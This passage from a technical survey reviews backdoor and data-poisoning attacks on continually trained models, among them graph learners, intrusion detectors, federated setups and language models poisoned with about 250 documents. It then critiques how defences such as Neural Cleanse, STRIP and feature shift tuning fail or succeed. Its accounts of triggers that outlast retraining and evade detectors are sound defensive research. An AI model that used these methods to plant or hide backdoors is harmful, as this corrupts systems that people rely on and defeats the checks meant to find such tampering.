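−log [ exp(s(g_b, g_c)/τ) / Σᵣ exp(s(g_b, gᵣ)/τ) ]

where the sum includes g_c and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The result is low when g_b is closer to the gradient of the whole task than to any of the random ones. A further term in the attacker's objective keeps the trigger's effect on a node similar from one round of message passing to the next.

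Both the agreement term and the message-passing term seem to matter in practice. Without the agreement term, the backdoor did not persist well on a collection of linked products. Without the message-passing term, the attack success rate on CoraFull in the class-incremental setting fell from 99 to 92 per cent. The theory is less convincing, because the attacker computes g_c after clean training has finished, when the gradient should be close to zero and its direction may be mostly noise. The proof limits how far the backdoor loss can rise, but the limit becomes looser as later updates add up.

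The attack's final class-incremental ASR was 94 to 100 per cent across all four collections and two replay learners, and clean accuracy was at most three points below that of an unpoisoned model. Changing the order of the tasks made little difference. Against a learner that gives each task its own prompts and does not change them afterwards, the ASR stayed at 100 per cent. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' warning that freezing a module can also preserve a backdoor inside it.

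These tests measure ASR only on nodes from the first task. They show that the attack persists, but not whether it spreads to classes from other suppliers, as AOP does.

The attacker also has more power than a data supplier would. The paper's introduction describes an adversary who can only poison early training data, but its formal threat model lets the adversary manipulate the loss, the optimisation and the weights throughout the first task. A company that only supplies the first batch of records could not carry out the attack as tested, so the results apply best to a contractor who trains the first version of a model and then hands it over.

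### Sensors and intrusion detectors

An intrusion detection system sorts network traffic into harmless traffic and various kinds of attack. It has to keep learning because new attacks appear, and some of the traffic it learns from may come from machines that an attacker controls.

*Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026) considers connected devices, such as industrial sensors, that send their data to a central model. The attacker controls a few of the devices and can also observe the model's loss on each training sample, which an ordinary sensor could not do. The model uses synaptic intelligence, a method that penalises changes to important weights. The attacker trains a second network to generate triggers that make the model rely on the same weights it uses for normal data. The model should then classify an anomaly as normal if it contains the trigger.

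The experiment simulated the compromised devices using a public dataset of about a million traffic records from a network of 420 machines and 30 servers, rather than readings from physical sensors. Salish and Kuniyilh put triggers on up to a quarter of the normal training data. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. A perfect detector scores 1. When they poisoned a fifth of the normal data, the score on clean data was 0.93 in their table and 0.91 in their text, compared with 0.94 without an attack. On data with triggers, it was about 0.7.

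This is weak evidence of a lasting backdoor. The paper gives an F1 score of 0.7 but no attack success rate, so we can't tell how many triggered anomalies passed as normal. It also reports no test of the trigger on a clean model or of the backdoor after further clean tasks. The attack requires a few compromised sensors to produce a fifth of all normal data, which is unlikely in a large network. The paper argues that replay strengthens backdoors but does not test this.

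In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) poisoned a replay buffer directly. Their attacker can rewrite stored samples but cannot access the model's weights. This attacker is more like someone who has broken into the storage system or the labeling process than like a supplier.

The trigger is a pattern in the time between data packets, which an attacker can produce by sending packets at a chosen pace. The attacker adds the pattern to some stored samples and labels them as harmless. An attack with the same timing should then get past the detector. Ariffin and colleagues simulated this on a public dataset of 1.1 million traffic records, divided into four tasks of two classes each. The buffer held 1, 5 or 10 per cent of each class's training data.

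| Size of buffer | Clean accuracy | Average F1 over the eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| 5% | 99.82% | 0.905 |
| 10% | 97.76% | 0.893 |

An operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack, at least with the two smaller buffers. The average F1 score fell more, but it is an unreliable warning sign because one class has only two test records, and misclassifying one of them would lower the average by about 0.04.

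The success rates are less certain. Ariffin and colleagues estimated them by subtracting a clean model's error count from the poisoned model's and dividing the result by the number of newly triggered records, rather than by counting the triggered records that passed as harmless. Three of their nine results are impossible, at 150, 199 and 220 per cent. They explain that one of these tests used only 20 triggered records, so chance differences between the models had a large effect. In the other two, the test data still contained triggers from an earlier round. The remaining six results range from 95 to 100 per cent, but they rely on the same method, one dataset and one random starting point. The attack probably works, but its exact success rate is unknown.

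The same attacker can also cause obvious damage. When Ariffin and colleagues gave every stored sample a wrong label, overall accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent even with the smallest buffer.

**Why replay renews a backdoor.** Clean data affect a backdoor only as a side effect, but a poisoned sample in the buffer teaches the rule directly, each time the training program draws it. Suppose a training step combines the clean gradient g_c with the gradient g_b of the stored poisoned samples, which have a small weight ρ. The backdoor loss then changes by approximately

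−η (g_b · g_c) − ηρ |g_b|²

The first term is the side effect of clean training. The second is never positive, so replaying the poisoned samples pushes the backdoor loss down. If clean training weakens the backdoor, the model fits the poisoned samples less well. Their gradient then usually grows, so replaying them restores the backdoor more strongly.

A supplier may get poisoned samples into the buffer without breaking into anything. If the supermarket stores a random 50 of supplier A's 500 apple photographs, it will keep an average of two of the 20 with stickers, and the chance of keeping at least one is about 88 per cent. The intrusion detector experiment does not show whether so few would be enough, because the attacker poisoned the buffer again after every task. Poisoning it only once, early on, might have a weaker effect.

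### Parties that send updates instead of data

In federated learning, the suppliers keep their data. Several hospitals might each train a copy of a shared model on their own scans and send only the resulting weight changes to a central server. The server combines them, usually as a weighted average:

new weights = old weights + Σ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from hospital k, nₖ the number of scans it claims to have used and n the total.

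The server can check the size and direction of each hospital's change and use its own images to test the combined model. It cannot see the hospitals' scans or labels, or confirm that a hospital followed the agreed training procedure. To protect patients' privacy, some systems add encryption that reveals only the sum of all the changes, so the server cannot even compare one hospital's contribution with another's.

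A dishonest participant has more freedom than supplier A because it controls its own training program as well as its data, so it can choose which weights carry the backdoor. Averaging reduces its influence. If ten hospitals have equal weight, each contributes a tenth of the final change. The attacker could multiply its change by ten to compensate, but a server that compares the sizes of changes would detect this. The attacker could also send changes of normal size in every round, which would keep renewing the backdoor.

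Continual learning makes it easier for a participant to hide that it is renewing a backdoor. Each participant may keep its own replay buffer, which the server cannot inspect for poisoned samples. A participant can also attribute an unusual update to changes in its data, which are the reason for continual training.

These risks follow from what each party controls, and the sensor experiments do not measure them. Salish and Kuniyilh list federated updates among possible attack routes, but the devices in their design send data to the central model. The latent attack by Guo and colleagues is closer to federated learning because its attacker controls the training of one task. But nobody averaged that attacker's weights with those of honest participants, so its ASR is not an estimate for that setting.

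### Language models trained in stages

Developers usually train a large language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples. Anyone who can publish or edit web pages may contribute to the first stage, and outside contractors often write examples for the second.

In most earlier studies of the first stage of training, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. For a big model, even a tenth of a per cent would be too much text for an attacker to control in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned text or on the number of poisoned documents.

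The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

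The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. The trigger raised perplexity by over 200, and an increase of 50 corresponds to noticeably damaged output. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would compensate for the greater amount of clean text.

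The result is another reason to report the size of an attack as a number of samples as well as a percentage. A developer cannot assume that adding clean data will make a fixed amount of poisoned data harmless. But writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a more complicated one.

It also doesn't test whether a backdoor persists, because the poisoned documents were spread throughout training. A single supplier's documents might instead arrive together and be followed by a long period of clean text.

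A smaller experiment comes closer to that situation. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When the attack success rate had reached almost 100 per cent, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples with clean ones. With one mixture, it fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, the researchers draw no conclusion about which mixture makes the backdoor last longest.

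In the experiment, the attack also needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch, the small group of samples used for a single weight update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the rule. If so, a malicious supplier may need more poisoned documents when the developer processes them all at once than when they are spread out.

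The nearest equivalent to an ordinary data supplier is a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the public model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They repeated some of the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, using the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers its customers. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They note that there has been less work on whether an attacker could infiltrate such contractors in practice.

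Cui and colleagues studied backdoors at a later stage, when users download a finished model and train it further. The attacker releases the poisoned model and has no influence afterwards. The user first fine-tunes it on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted, which should help remove the backdoor, and then on tasks from other fields.

In tests on models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, established attacks lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness after several rounds of training. Cui and colleagues, who tested ordinary fine-tuning, replay of old data and freezing part of the model, report that their own backdoor kept over 99 per cent of its effect. This result depends on a trigger optimised with access to the model's gradients, so it applies more to downloaded models than to purchased text. It may not carry over to every kind of learner, since the adapted version of the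 attack kept a success rate of only 68 per cent in the class-incremental test on CoraFull.

### Experiments and real incidents

In all of these experiments, researchers acted as the attacker, usually with public data and always with models they had trained or adapted for the purpose. The results show what is technically possible under the stated conditions. They include no documented case of a real supplier planting a backdoor in a continually trained system, and they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

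A lack of reported incidents would not be strong evidence of safety, because backdoors are hard to notice in normal use. Even a wrong answer that raises suspicion can look like an ordinary mistake of the kind every classifier makes.

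## Do standard backdoor defences work here?

Most backdoor defences assume that a developer trains a model once, tests it with clean samples of every class, and then leaves it unchanged. Three studies tried seven of these defences on continual learners, each against a single attack. Only one defence, feature shift tuning (FST), removed AOP's backdoor, and it also lowered the model's accuracy.

### Searching the model for a small trigger

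Neural Cleanse relies on the idea that a backdoor lets a small change to any picture make the model assign it to one particular class. If supplier A has planted its backdoor, a small blue patch is enough to make the model classify every picture as an apple. Making a model without a backdoor classify every picture as a carrot would probably require covering a large part of each picture.

The program therefore takes each class in turn and searches for a pattern that sends all pictures to it. A mask marks which pixels the pattern replaces. In simplified form, the program minimises

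loss for the chosen class + λ × size of the mask

where λ sets how strongly it prefers small masks. It then compares the results for all classes. An anomaly index measures how unusual a class's pattern is, and a value above 2 counts as a warning.

Nguyen and colleagues attacked an L2P model with AOP and ran Neural Cleanse on it after the first, fifth and tenth of ten ImageNet-R tasks. Neural Cleanse did not flag the model any of the three times. They do not explain why, but AOP's trigger hardly fits the assumption that a small mask can reproduce the trigger. It changes the whole picture slightly, so the mask would have to be very large.

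The defence had already missed the backdoor after the first task, before any later training, so forgetting and later updates can't have caused the failure. The result is also weak evidence about supplier A's sticker, which is much closer to the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was made to find.

### Testing suspicious inputs

STRIP checks pictures while the model is in use. It blends a suspicious picture with clean pictures from several classes and examines the model's predictions. Blending a picture of cherries with one of leeks usually makes a model without a backdoor less certain. But if the cherries have a sticker that activates a backdoor, a backdoored model may keep predicting "apple" whatever the other picture shows.

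The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. STRIP flags a picture if the entropy of its blended versions is unusually low.

Nguyen and colleagues tested STRIP after each of the ten tasks. It could not separate triggered pictures from clean ones because their entropy was in a similar range.

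One possible reason is that blending dilutes AOP's faint pattern. If each picture contributes half, the amplified trigger shrinks from 48 colour steps to 24. That is still more than the 16 steps in the poisoned training images, so dilution alone may not explain the result. The content of the second picture may also disturb the pattern.

SentiNet uses the kind of attention map described earlier to look for a single region that determines a picture's label, then pastes that region onto other pictures. If the model gives them all the same label, the region probably contains a trigger.

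Guo and colleagues tested SentiNet on a ResNet-18 trained with LwF on Split CIFAR-10. They used a fixed-trigger version of their latent attack that they had adapted to this defence. SentiNet reduced the ASR only from 90 to 89.5 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 83 to 81 per cent.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack evades SentiNet. This holds for the adapted version, but they give no result for an unadapted one. Their attention maps suggest that the unadapted version might have been easier to catch. In an example with DGR, the maps for the latent attack highlight the trigger through all five tasks, which is the sign SentiNet uses to detect an attack.

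A supplier who can only alter photographs would also have fewer ways than this attacker to hide a visible patch from SentiNet. A pattern like AOP's would probably be harder for SentiNet to detect, because no single region contains it.

### Separating the training images

Activation clustering examines the training data instead of the model's inputs. Suppose supplier C has labelled plums with a green dot as cherries. The trained model gives the same answer for these plums and for real cherries, but it computes that answer differently, so its neurons' activity should differ between the two groups.

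Zhong and colleagues applied the method after the model had trained on a task. Their program sorted the training images by the class the model predicted. For each image, it recorded the activity in a layer near the output and compressed it to two numbers. It then split the images in each class into two groups and measured how clearly the groups separated. A clear split is suspicious if one group is about as large as the expected number of poisoned images.

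They tested this on DGR after poisoning the last of ten permuted MNIST tasks. The attacker had put the checkerboard on 3,000 images and labelled them 0. Class 0 had the clearest split. One of its groups contained 3,021 images, of which 2,896 were poisoned, so the method found 96.5 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly included 125 clean ones. The average of the images in this group showed the checkerboard, so a developer could have seen the trigger.

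The conditions favoured the defender. A permuted MNIST task has about 6,000 genuine zeros, so roughly a third of the images labelled 0 were poisoned, and most of these showed other digits. In contrast, AOP's poisoned photographs have correct labels, and against L2P the attacker may need only five of them in a class of 120. A program that splits the class into two groups might well divide it by background or style, leaving the five poisoned photographs scattered across both groups.

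Judging the groups by size also requires some idea of the poisoning rate, which a developer normally doesn't have. On CUB200, AOP's supplier typically poisons 25 of 30 photographs. A developer who assumed the smaller group was poisoned would throw away the five clean photographs.

In the MNIST test, the method missed 104 poisoned images. That may be enough to matter, since about 60 severely damaged EWC when Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task. They propose correcting the labels of the poisoned images the method finds and training the model on them again. The corrected images would outnumber the missed ones by about 28 to 1 and would train the model to ignore the checkerboard. This repair looks promising, but Zhong and colleagues report no accuracy or ASR for a repaired model.

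### Checks that go out of date

Because every new task changes the model, the developer has to repeat these checks after each one. With ten tasks of 20 classes each, Neural Cleanse has to search for 20 patterns after the first task, 40 after the second and so on, or 1,100 in total. Checking only the finished model takes 200 searches.

Warning thresholds may also need to change as the model learns new tasks. *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the AOP paper, shows entropy values from the STRIP test. For both clean and triggered pictures, they fall from about 2.45–2.48 after the first task to about 2.1–2.4 after the tenth. A developer who kept a threshold set just below the first range would be flagging almost every picture by then.

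Early checks also have fewer classes to compare. After the first task, the supermarket's model recognises only apples and pears. Neural Cleanse would find one pattern for each, and if the apple pattern were smaller, the developer could not tell which of the two was unusual. The comparison becomes more informative as more suppliers deliver their classes, but by then the developer may have deleted supplier A's photographs.

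A developer that deletes a supplier's training images can no longer use activation clustering to check them. It can still run Neural Cleanse and STRIP on the current model, but both need clean images. If the developer has kept none from earlier tasks, it must use images from the current task or find substitutes, which could make the checks less reliable for the older classes.

### Retraining without finding the trigger first

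A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without first confirming that one exists. In plain fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on clean data, hoping that it forgets the trigger.

Pham and colleagues illustrate why fine-tuning can work against conventional backdoors. They moved a model's weights in a straight line from their backdoored values to their values after fine-tuning. Along the way, the loss on poisoned samples rose and the attack success rate (ASR) fell, while clean accuracy stayed stable. A model can therefore forget such a backdoor without losing its legitimate skills.

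Fine-tuning failed against AOP. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned an attacked L2P model on 1,200 stored images, about six per class. The ASR was 99.6 per cent for L2P without a defence, 99.0 per cent after ten passes over these images and 97.0 per cent after twenty. They report that fine-tuning preserved clean accuracy.

The failure is not surprising, because the attacker designs AOP's trigger to survive further clean training, and fine-tuning is more of the same treatment.

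I-BAU retrains the model in a more targeted way. It looks for small changes to the input that cause the most errors, then adjusts the model to answer correctly in spite of them. If θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change to a picture x with correct label y, the aim is

min over θ of [ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

with a limit on the size of δ. The assumption is that a backdoor's trigger will be among the most harmful small changes, so a model that resists them will also resist the trigger.

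Guo and colleagues tested I-BAU in the same setting as SentiNet, again with an attack adapted to the defence. I-BAU reduced the ASR only from 90 to 88 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 83 to 79 per cent. As with SentiNet, there is no result for an unadapted attack, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the adaptation.

I-BAU's assumption seems to fit AOP's trigger better than Neural Cleanse's does, because a small change can be spread over the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues did not test I-BAU.

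### What feature shift tuning costs

FST changes the model more drastically. It discards the weights of the final classifier and trains new ones on a small set of clean images. To keep the new weights from returning to their old values, it minimises roughly

loss on the stored images + α × similarity between new and old classifier weights

where α sets the strength of the second term. Plain fine-tuning can leave the link between the trigger and the target class in place. FST is meant to break it.

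The defence reduced AOP's ASR to zero in all six runs that *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* reports for L2P on ten ImageNet-R tasks. The table shows the clean accuracy in these runs. Without a defence, the attacked model's clean accuracy was 62.4 per cent. The higher value of α was ten times the lower one.

| Stored images | Passes over the images | α | Clean accuracy | Loss in points |
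|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | Lower | 41.8% | 20.7 |
| 600 | 20 | Lower | 38.9% | 23.6 |
| 600 | 10 | Higher | 40.5% | 21.9 |
| 1,200 | 10 | Lower | 56.9% | 5.6 |
| 1,200 | 20 | Lower | 53.8% | 8.7 |
| 1,200 | 10 | Higher | 55.3% | 7.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues call FST impractical because it severely reduces accuracy, does not establish whether an attack took place, and requires stored data from all tasks.

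The first reason depends on how many images the developer has kept. With 600, or three per class, the model lost about a third of its accuracy and would be of little use. With 1,200, the best run lost 5.6 points. Doubling the number of images recovered about 15 points in each setting, far more than any other change. No test used more than 1,200 images, so it is unknown whether ten or twenty per class would close the remaining gap.

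The settings may not have been the best either. Twenty passes gave lower accuracy than ten, perhaps because the model overfitted to so few pictures. The ASR had already reached zero after ten passes, so the extra training didn't help. Fewer than ten passes might have reduced accuracy less.

"Impractical" is therefore too strong a word when the developer has good evidence of a backdoor. A supermarket would probably accept a loss of 5.6 points to remove a trigger that works 99.6 per cent of the time, at least until it could train a new model. The second reason is stronger when the developer has no such evidence, because using FST after every task as a precaution would repeatedly damage models that nobody had attacked.

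The third reason is more serious for some data than for others. A supermarket can easily keep six photographs of each fruit, but a developer that has promised a hospital to delete its scans can't keep any. A developer that is allowed to store old samples could also use them for replay from the start, so it would have less reason to choose a prompt-based learner.

The stored images must also be clean, which is hard to ensure when the dishonest supplier is unknown. If the developer keeps six random images from each class, and AOP's supplier has poisoned 25 of its 120, the chance that at least one of the six is poisoned is about 76 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues describe FST as using clean data and do not report a test with a contaminated store, so it is unclear whether a single poisoned image would restore the backdoor.

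FST's success also somewhat supports the simpler explanation of AOP, that it works through the shared classifier and not mainly through prompt selection. The ASR fell to zero when FST replaced the classifier, and hardly changed when plain fine-tuning kept it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because FST can also change other trainable parts of the model.

Replacing the classifier is also why the repair causes forgetting. The old classifier learned from about 120 images per class, while the new one has to relearn all 200 classes from three or six images each. If the model was trained only once, the developer may still have the full training set and can use more of it to limit the forgetting, but in continual learning the developer has often deleted those images.

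A repaired model also has to keep learning new tasks. If the dishonest supplier provides data again for a later task, the developer may need to repeat the repair, this time with more classes to relearn. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of a single repair, so their figures don't show how much accuracy the model would lose over several.

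## Which defences were designed for continual learning?

Feature shift tuning removed AOP's backdoor, but it needs clean images of every class and lowers the model's accuracy. Ideally, a defence for continual learning would check each delivery when it arrives, without needing images from earlier suppliers, as the method by Lin and colleagues does. In their tests, it reduced the ASR to between 0.07 and 1.20 per cent, with clean accuracy above 90 per cent. However, every attack they tried changes the labels of the poisoned images, which makes the poison easier to find than AOP's.

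### Sorting each delivery into two groups

The developer starts with a frozen pre-trained vision transformer, which converts each image x into a feature vector F(x). The program scales every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts:

u(x) = F(x) / |F(x)|

The program first checks whether each label is one of the classes the developer ordered for the task. If supplier C was supposed to deliver plums and cherries, the program treats any photograph labelled "apple" as suspicious and sets it aside, whatever the photograph shows.

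It then splits the images of each remaining class into two groups by looking for two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, that minimise

Σ min( |u(x) − μ₁|², |u(x) − μ₂|² )

The program assigns each image to the group with the closer centre. It then calculates the average distance from each group's images to its centre, and sets aside the group with the smaller average. Lin and colleagues expect poisoned images to form the more compact group because they share a trigger, whereas ordinary photographs of a class vary more.

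Activation clustering instead evaluates the two groups by size, and it examines a model that has already been trained on the poisoned images. The program by Lin and colleagues uses a network that was never trained on images with the trigger. If supplier C labels plum images containing a green dot as cherries, this network can probably separate them from real cherry images, mainly because they show plums.

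A class without any poison can also split into two groups, such as photographs taken indoors and outdoors. The program therefore keeps the whole class if the smaller group contains more than 35 per cent of the images, unless the class is unusually large. It also keeps any class with fewer than ten images. But if a clean class splits unevenly, the program sets aside good photographs.

### Recovering useful images

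To recover some of the suspicious images, the program first trains a small new module on the images it kept. This module and those from earlier tasks then classify each suspicious image. The most confident module's prediction, y, becomes the image's provisional label.

The program accepts this label only if the image fits class y well enough, which it measures by comparing two gradients:

D(x) = 1 − (g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|)

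Here g is the gradient of the image's loss with respect to the classifier weights for class y, and g_ref is the corresponding gradient for the average features of the images the program kept in that class. D is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The program adds images with a D below a chosen threshold to the training set with their new labels and discards the others.

If this works, a plum with a green dot returns with the label "plum", and training on it teaches the model that the dot does not mean cherries. The repair described earlier for activation clustering works similarly.

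The gradients contribute less than the formula suggests. If h(x) is the vector that enters the classifier and p is the probability the model gives to class y, the gradient is

g = (p − 1) h(x)

The factor p − 1 is negative for both the image and the reference, so it cancels when the program compares their directions. D is therefore 1 minus the cosine similarity between two sets of features, and the program could do the same test without gradients.

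Lin and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation but report that the gradient scores separate correct from incorrect labels better than distances between features do. Those distances use only the frozen network's features, while the gradients also reflect features from the newly trained module, which may explain the improvement. The paper recommends comparing both measures on the same features but does not report doing so.

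The threshold has some effect on security. In tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10, thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3 kept the ASR at or below 0.02 per cent. The ASR rose to 0.31 per cent at 0.5 and 2.70 per cent at 0.7, as the program accepted more images with wrong labels.

### A separate module for each task

Each task has its own module, made up of a small layer and a classifier. The module stays frozen after training. Ten modules increase the parameter count from about 86 to 91 million. Freezing a module would also preserve any backdoor the sorting missed.

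At test time, the system has to choose a module without being told the task. For each class j in task i, it stores the average feature vector Sᵢⱼ of the kept and recovered images, scaled to length 1. It then chooses the module

i* = argminᵢ minⱼ |u(x) − Sᵢⱼ|

In other words, it finds the class average closest to the image and uses the module that learned that class.

A simpler system could choose the module with the most confident answer, but a backdoor can make a module very confident. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, choosing by distance instead of confidence lowered the ASR from 1.47 to 0.07 per cent. One likely reason is that a small trigger hardly changes the frozen network's features. A carrot with supplier A's sticker would then go to the vegetable module, which has not learned to recognise apples.

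The system stores class averages and reference gradients but no old images. This makes it more compatible than a replay buffer with a promise to delete a hospital's scans, although the averages and gradients are still computed from those scans.

### Results against three attacks

Lin and colleagues tested their method in class-incremental learning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, divided into 5, 10 and 20 tasks. The attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the data in every task. The attacks were BadNets with a small white square as the trigger, a version of the latent attack by Guo and colleagues, and Red Alarm (Gao and Liu, 2025), which Lin and colleagues call CBACL.

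Red Alarm is designed to make a backdoor resist forgetting. In the version tested here, the attacker blends a pattern into the image at 20 per cent strength and changes the label to the target class. An additional loss term moves poisoned images close to the target class in the model's feature space. This term cannot affect the sorting step, because that step uses only the frozen network.

Both Red Alarm and the latent attack interfere with training, which an ordinary supplier cannot do. The developer must control training to run the defence, so it is unclear how closely these tests match the original attacks.

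The table compares the defence with GEM, a learner that uses stored images to block updates that would harm earlier tasks. GEM has no protection against backdoors.

| Data | Attack | Defence: ASR | Defence: clean accuracy | GEM: ASR | GEM: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.37% | 99% | 47.22% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent attack | 0.31% | 99% | 18.20% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Red Alarm | 0.51% | 99% | 10.80% | 96% |
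| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 0.07% | 91% | 2.45% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent attack | 0.12% | 92% | 14.50% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | Red Alarm | 0.45% | 92% | 1.88% | 75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 0.15% | 91% | 2.93% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Latent attack | 1.20% | 92% | 20.25% | 68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Red Alarm | 0.50% | 92% | 3.60% | 81% |

On the two larger datasets, BadNets and Red Alarm hardly worked against GEM or ER-ACE, two replay methods without a backdoor defence. A low ASR in these four tests is therefore not strong evidence that the new method works, although some other learners had ASRs above 40 per cent under the same attacks.

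A more informative comparison used the same modules with and without the sorting and recovery steps. Over three runs on CIFAR-100 with BadNets, the ASR averaged 27.5 per cent without these steps and 0.08 per cent with them. Clean accuracy was 90 per cent without them and 91 per cent with them. When the researchers kept the sorting but removed the separate modules, the ASR stayed at 0.10 per cent while accuracy fell to 35 per cent. The sorting therefore seems to stop the backdoor, and the modules prevent forgetting.

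### How much the label check explains

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker used the same target class throughout the sequence. If the attacker also did this in the main tests, only one task in each sequence contained the target class. In every other task, the poisoned images would all be labelled with a class the developer had not ordered, so the program could find them from their labels alone.

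On CIFAR-10, each of the five tasks has 10,000 training images, 500 of them poisoned. The label check alone would catch 2,000 of the 2,500 poisoned images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it would catch all the poison in 19 of the 20 tasks. A developer could easily add this check to any learner. Lin and colleagues do not report results for the label check alone, so we can't tell how much the clustering adds.

AOP would be a much harder test. Its poisoned apple images are correctly labelled and still look like apples, so the label check and the frozen network's features may both miss them. If the program split the apple images evenly by background, it would keep the whole class, including the poisoned ones.

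A few poisoned images are also hard to isolate. Suppose the features were single numbers, with 115 clean values following a normal distribution and five poisoned values at one point. Separating the poisoned values would be the best split only if they lay more than four standard deviations from the clean average. Otherwise, dividing the clean values would reduce the total squared distance more.

Even if the program did set AOP's poisoned photographs aside, the recovery step might bring them back, because it accepts images that fit their class. The defence's paper acknowledges that triggers could evade the sorting if they keep an image's features close to its class, and that attackers who adapt to the defence were not tested.

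### Doubts about the comparisons

Each result in the main comparison comes from a single run. The three repeated runs with BadNets on CIFAR-100 gave similar results for the new defence, but not for DER++, a replay method. DER++ had a clean accuracy of 33 per cent in the main comparison but averaged 43 per cent in the repeated runs, which varied by only about one point.

Some other figures are hard to explain. A fine-tuning defence reached 39 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when all the data were clean and 74 to 77 per cent when some were poisoned. No attack should improve accuracy that much. For Red Alarm on Tiny-ImageNet, two methods have the same accuracy and ASR to two decimal places. Another method has identical results for two different attacks on different datasets. These may be copying errors.

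The new method also made six passes over the data it used in each task, whereas the standard setting for the other methods was one pass. This extra training could account for some of its lead in accuracy. The threshold tests on CIFAR-10 gave accuracies of about 92 to 94 per cent, but the main comparison gave 99 per cent with the same attack and poisoning rate.

Two of the comparison methods help a continual learner resist adversarial perturbations, but neither is designed to detect backdoor samples in the training data. *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) introduces AFLC, and *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) introduces AIR. The high attack success rates against them show that resistance to adversarial perturbations does not necessarily extend to backdoors, but outperforming them is a modest achievement for a backdoor defence.

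The experiments also give conflicting results on label correction. In the repeated runs, the method reached 91.36 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 without label correction, slightly more than with it. In a separate experiment that added one component at a time, accuracy was 61.78 per cent before label correction was added and 90.67 per cent afterwards. The two versions without correction may have chosen their modules differently, one by distance and the other by confidence. That might explain the gap, but Lin and colleagues did not test it.

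### What the clustering proof establishes

Lin and colleagues also try to prove that the clustering separates clean from poisoned images. They assume that the centres of the two groups in the feature space are further apart than the sum of the groups' typical spreads. With enough images, the estimated centres then stay apart. The paper concludes that the program assigns the images to the correct groups, but separated centres do not guarantee this.

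Suppose again that the features are single numbers. Clean images average 0 and poisoned ones 2.1, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The centres are far enough apart to meet the assumption. But if the program divides the images halfway between them, about 15 per cent of each kind will fall on the wrong side. More images would make the estimates of the centres more precise but would not reduce this overlap.

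The proof also estimates each centre from images of only one kind, which assumes the images are already sorted. The method may still work well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Overpowering the trigger with a decoy

A developer can also leave the poisoned images in the training data and try to make their trigger ineffective. Umer (2023) proposed this approach in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* for invisible triggers, such as the faint frame from his earlier work with Polikar. The attacker has to keep the trigger faint to avoid notice, but the developer can train the model on a clearly visible random pattern, the decoy, which should influence the model more strongly than the trigger.

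The aim is to classify images correctly even when they contain the trigger. For instance, a model that has learned to recognise fruit in pictures with a bright frame might pay less attention to a faint pattern in those pictures.

The tests covered learners that replay stored or generated images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The journal version, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), reports that the defence made these learners considerably more robust. The defence does not require the developer to find the poisoned images or to know the target class or the trigger's shape, size or position, which is useful when any supplier could be dishonest.

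However, the defence depends on the trigger being weaker than the decoy. A decoy may not overpower Supplier A's blue sticker, which is clearly visible, or AOP's trigger, which the attacker makes three times stronger at test time. The results come from replay-based learners, so they may not apply to a prompt pool on a frozen network.

### When the developer sees only updates

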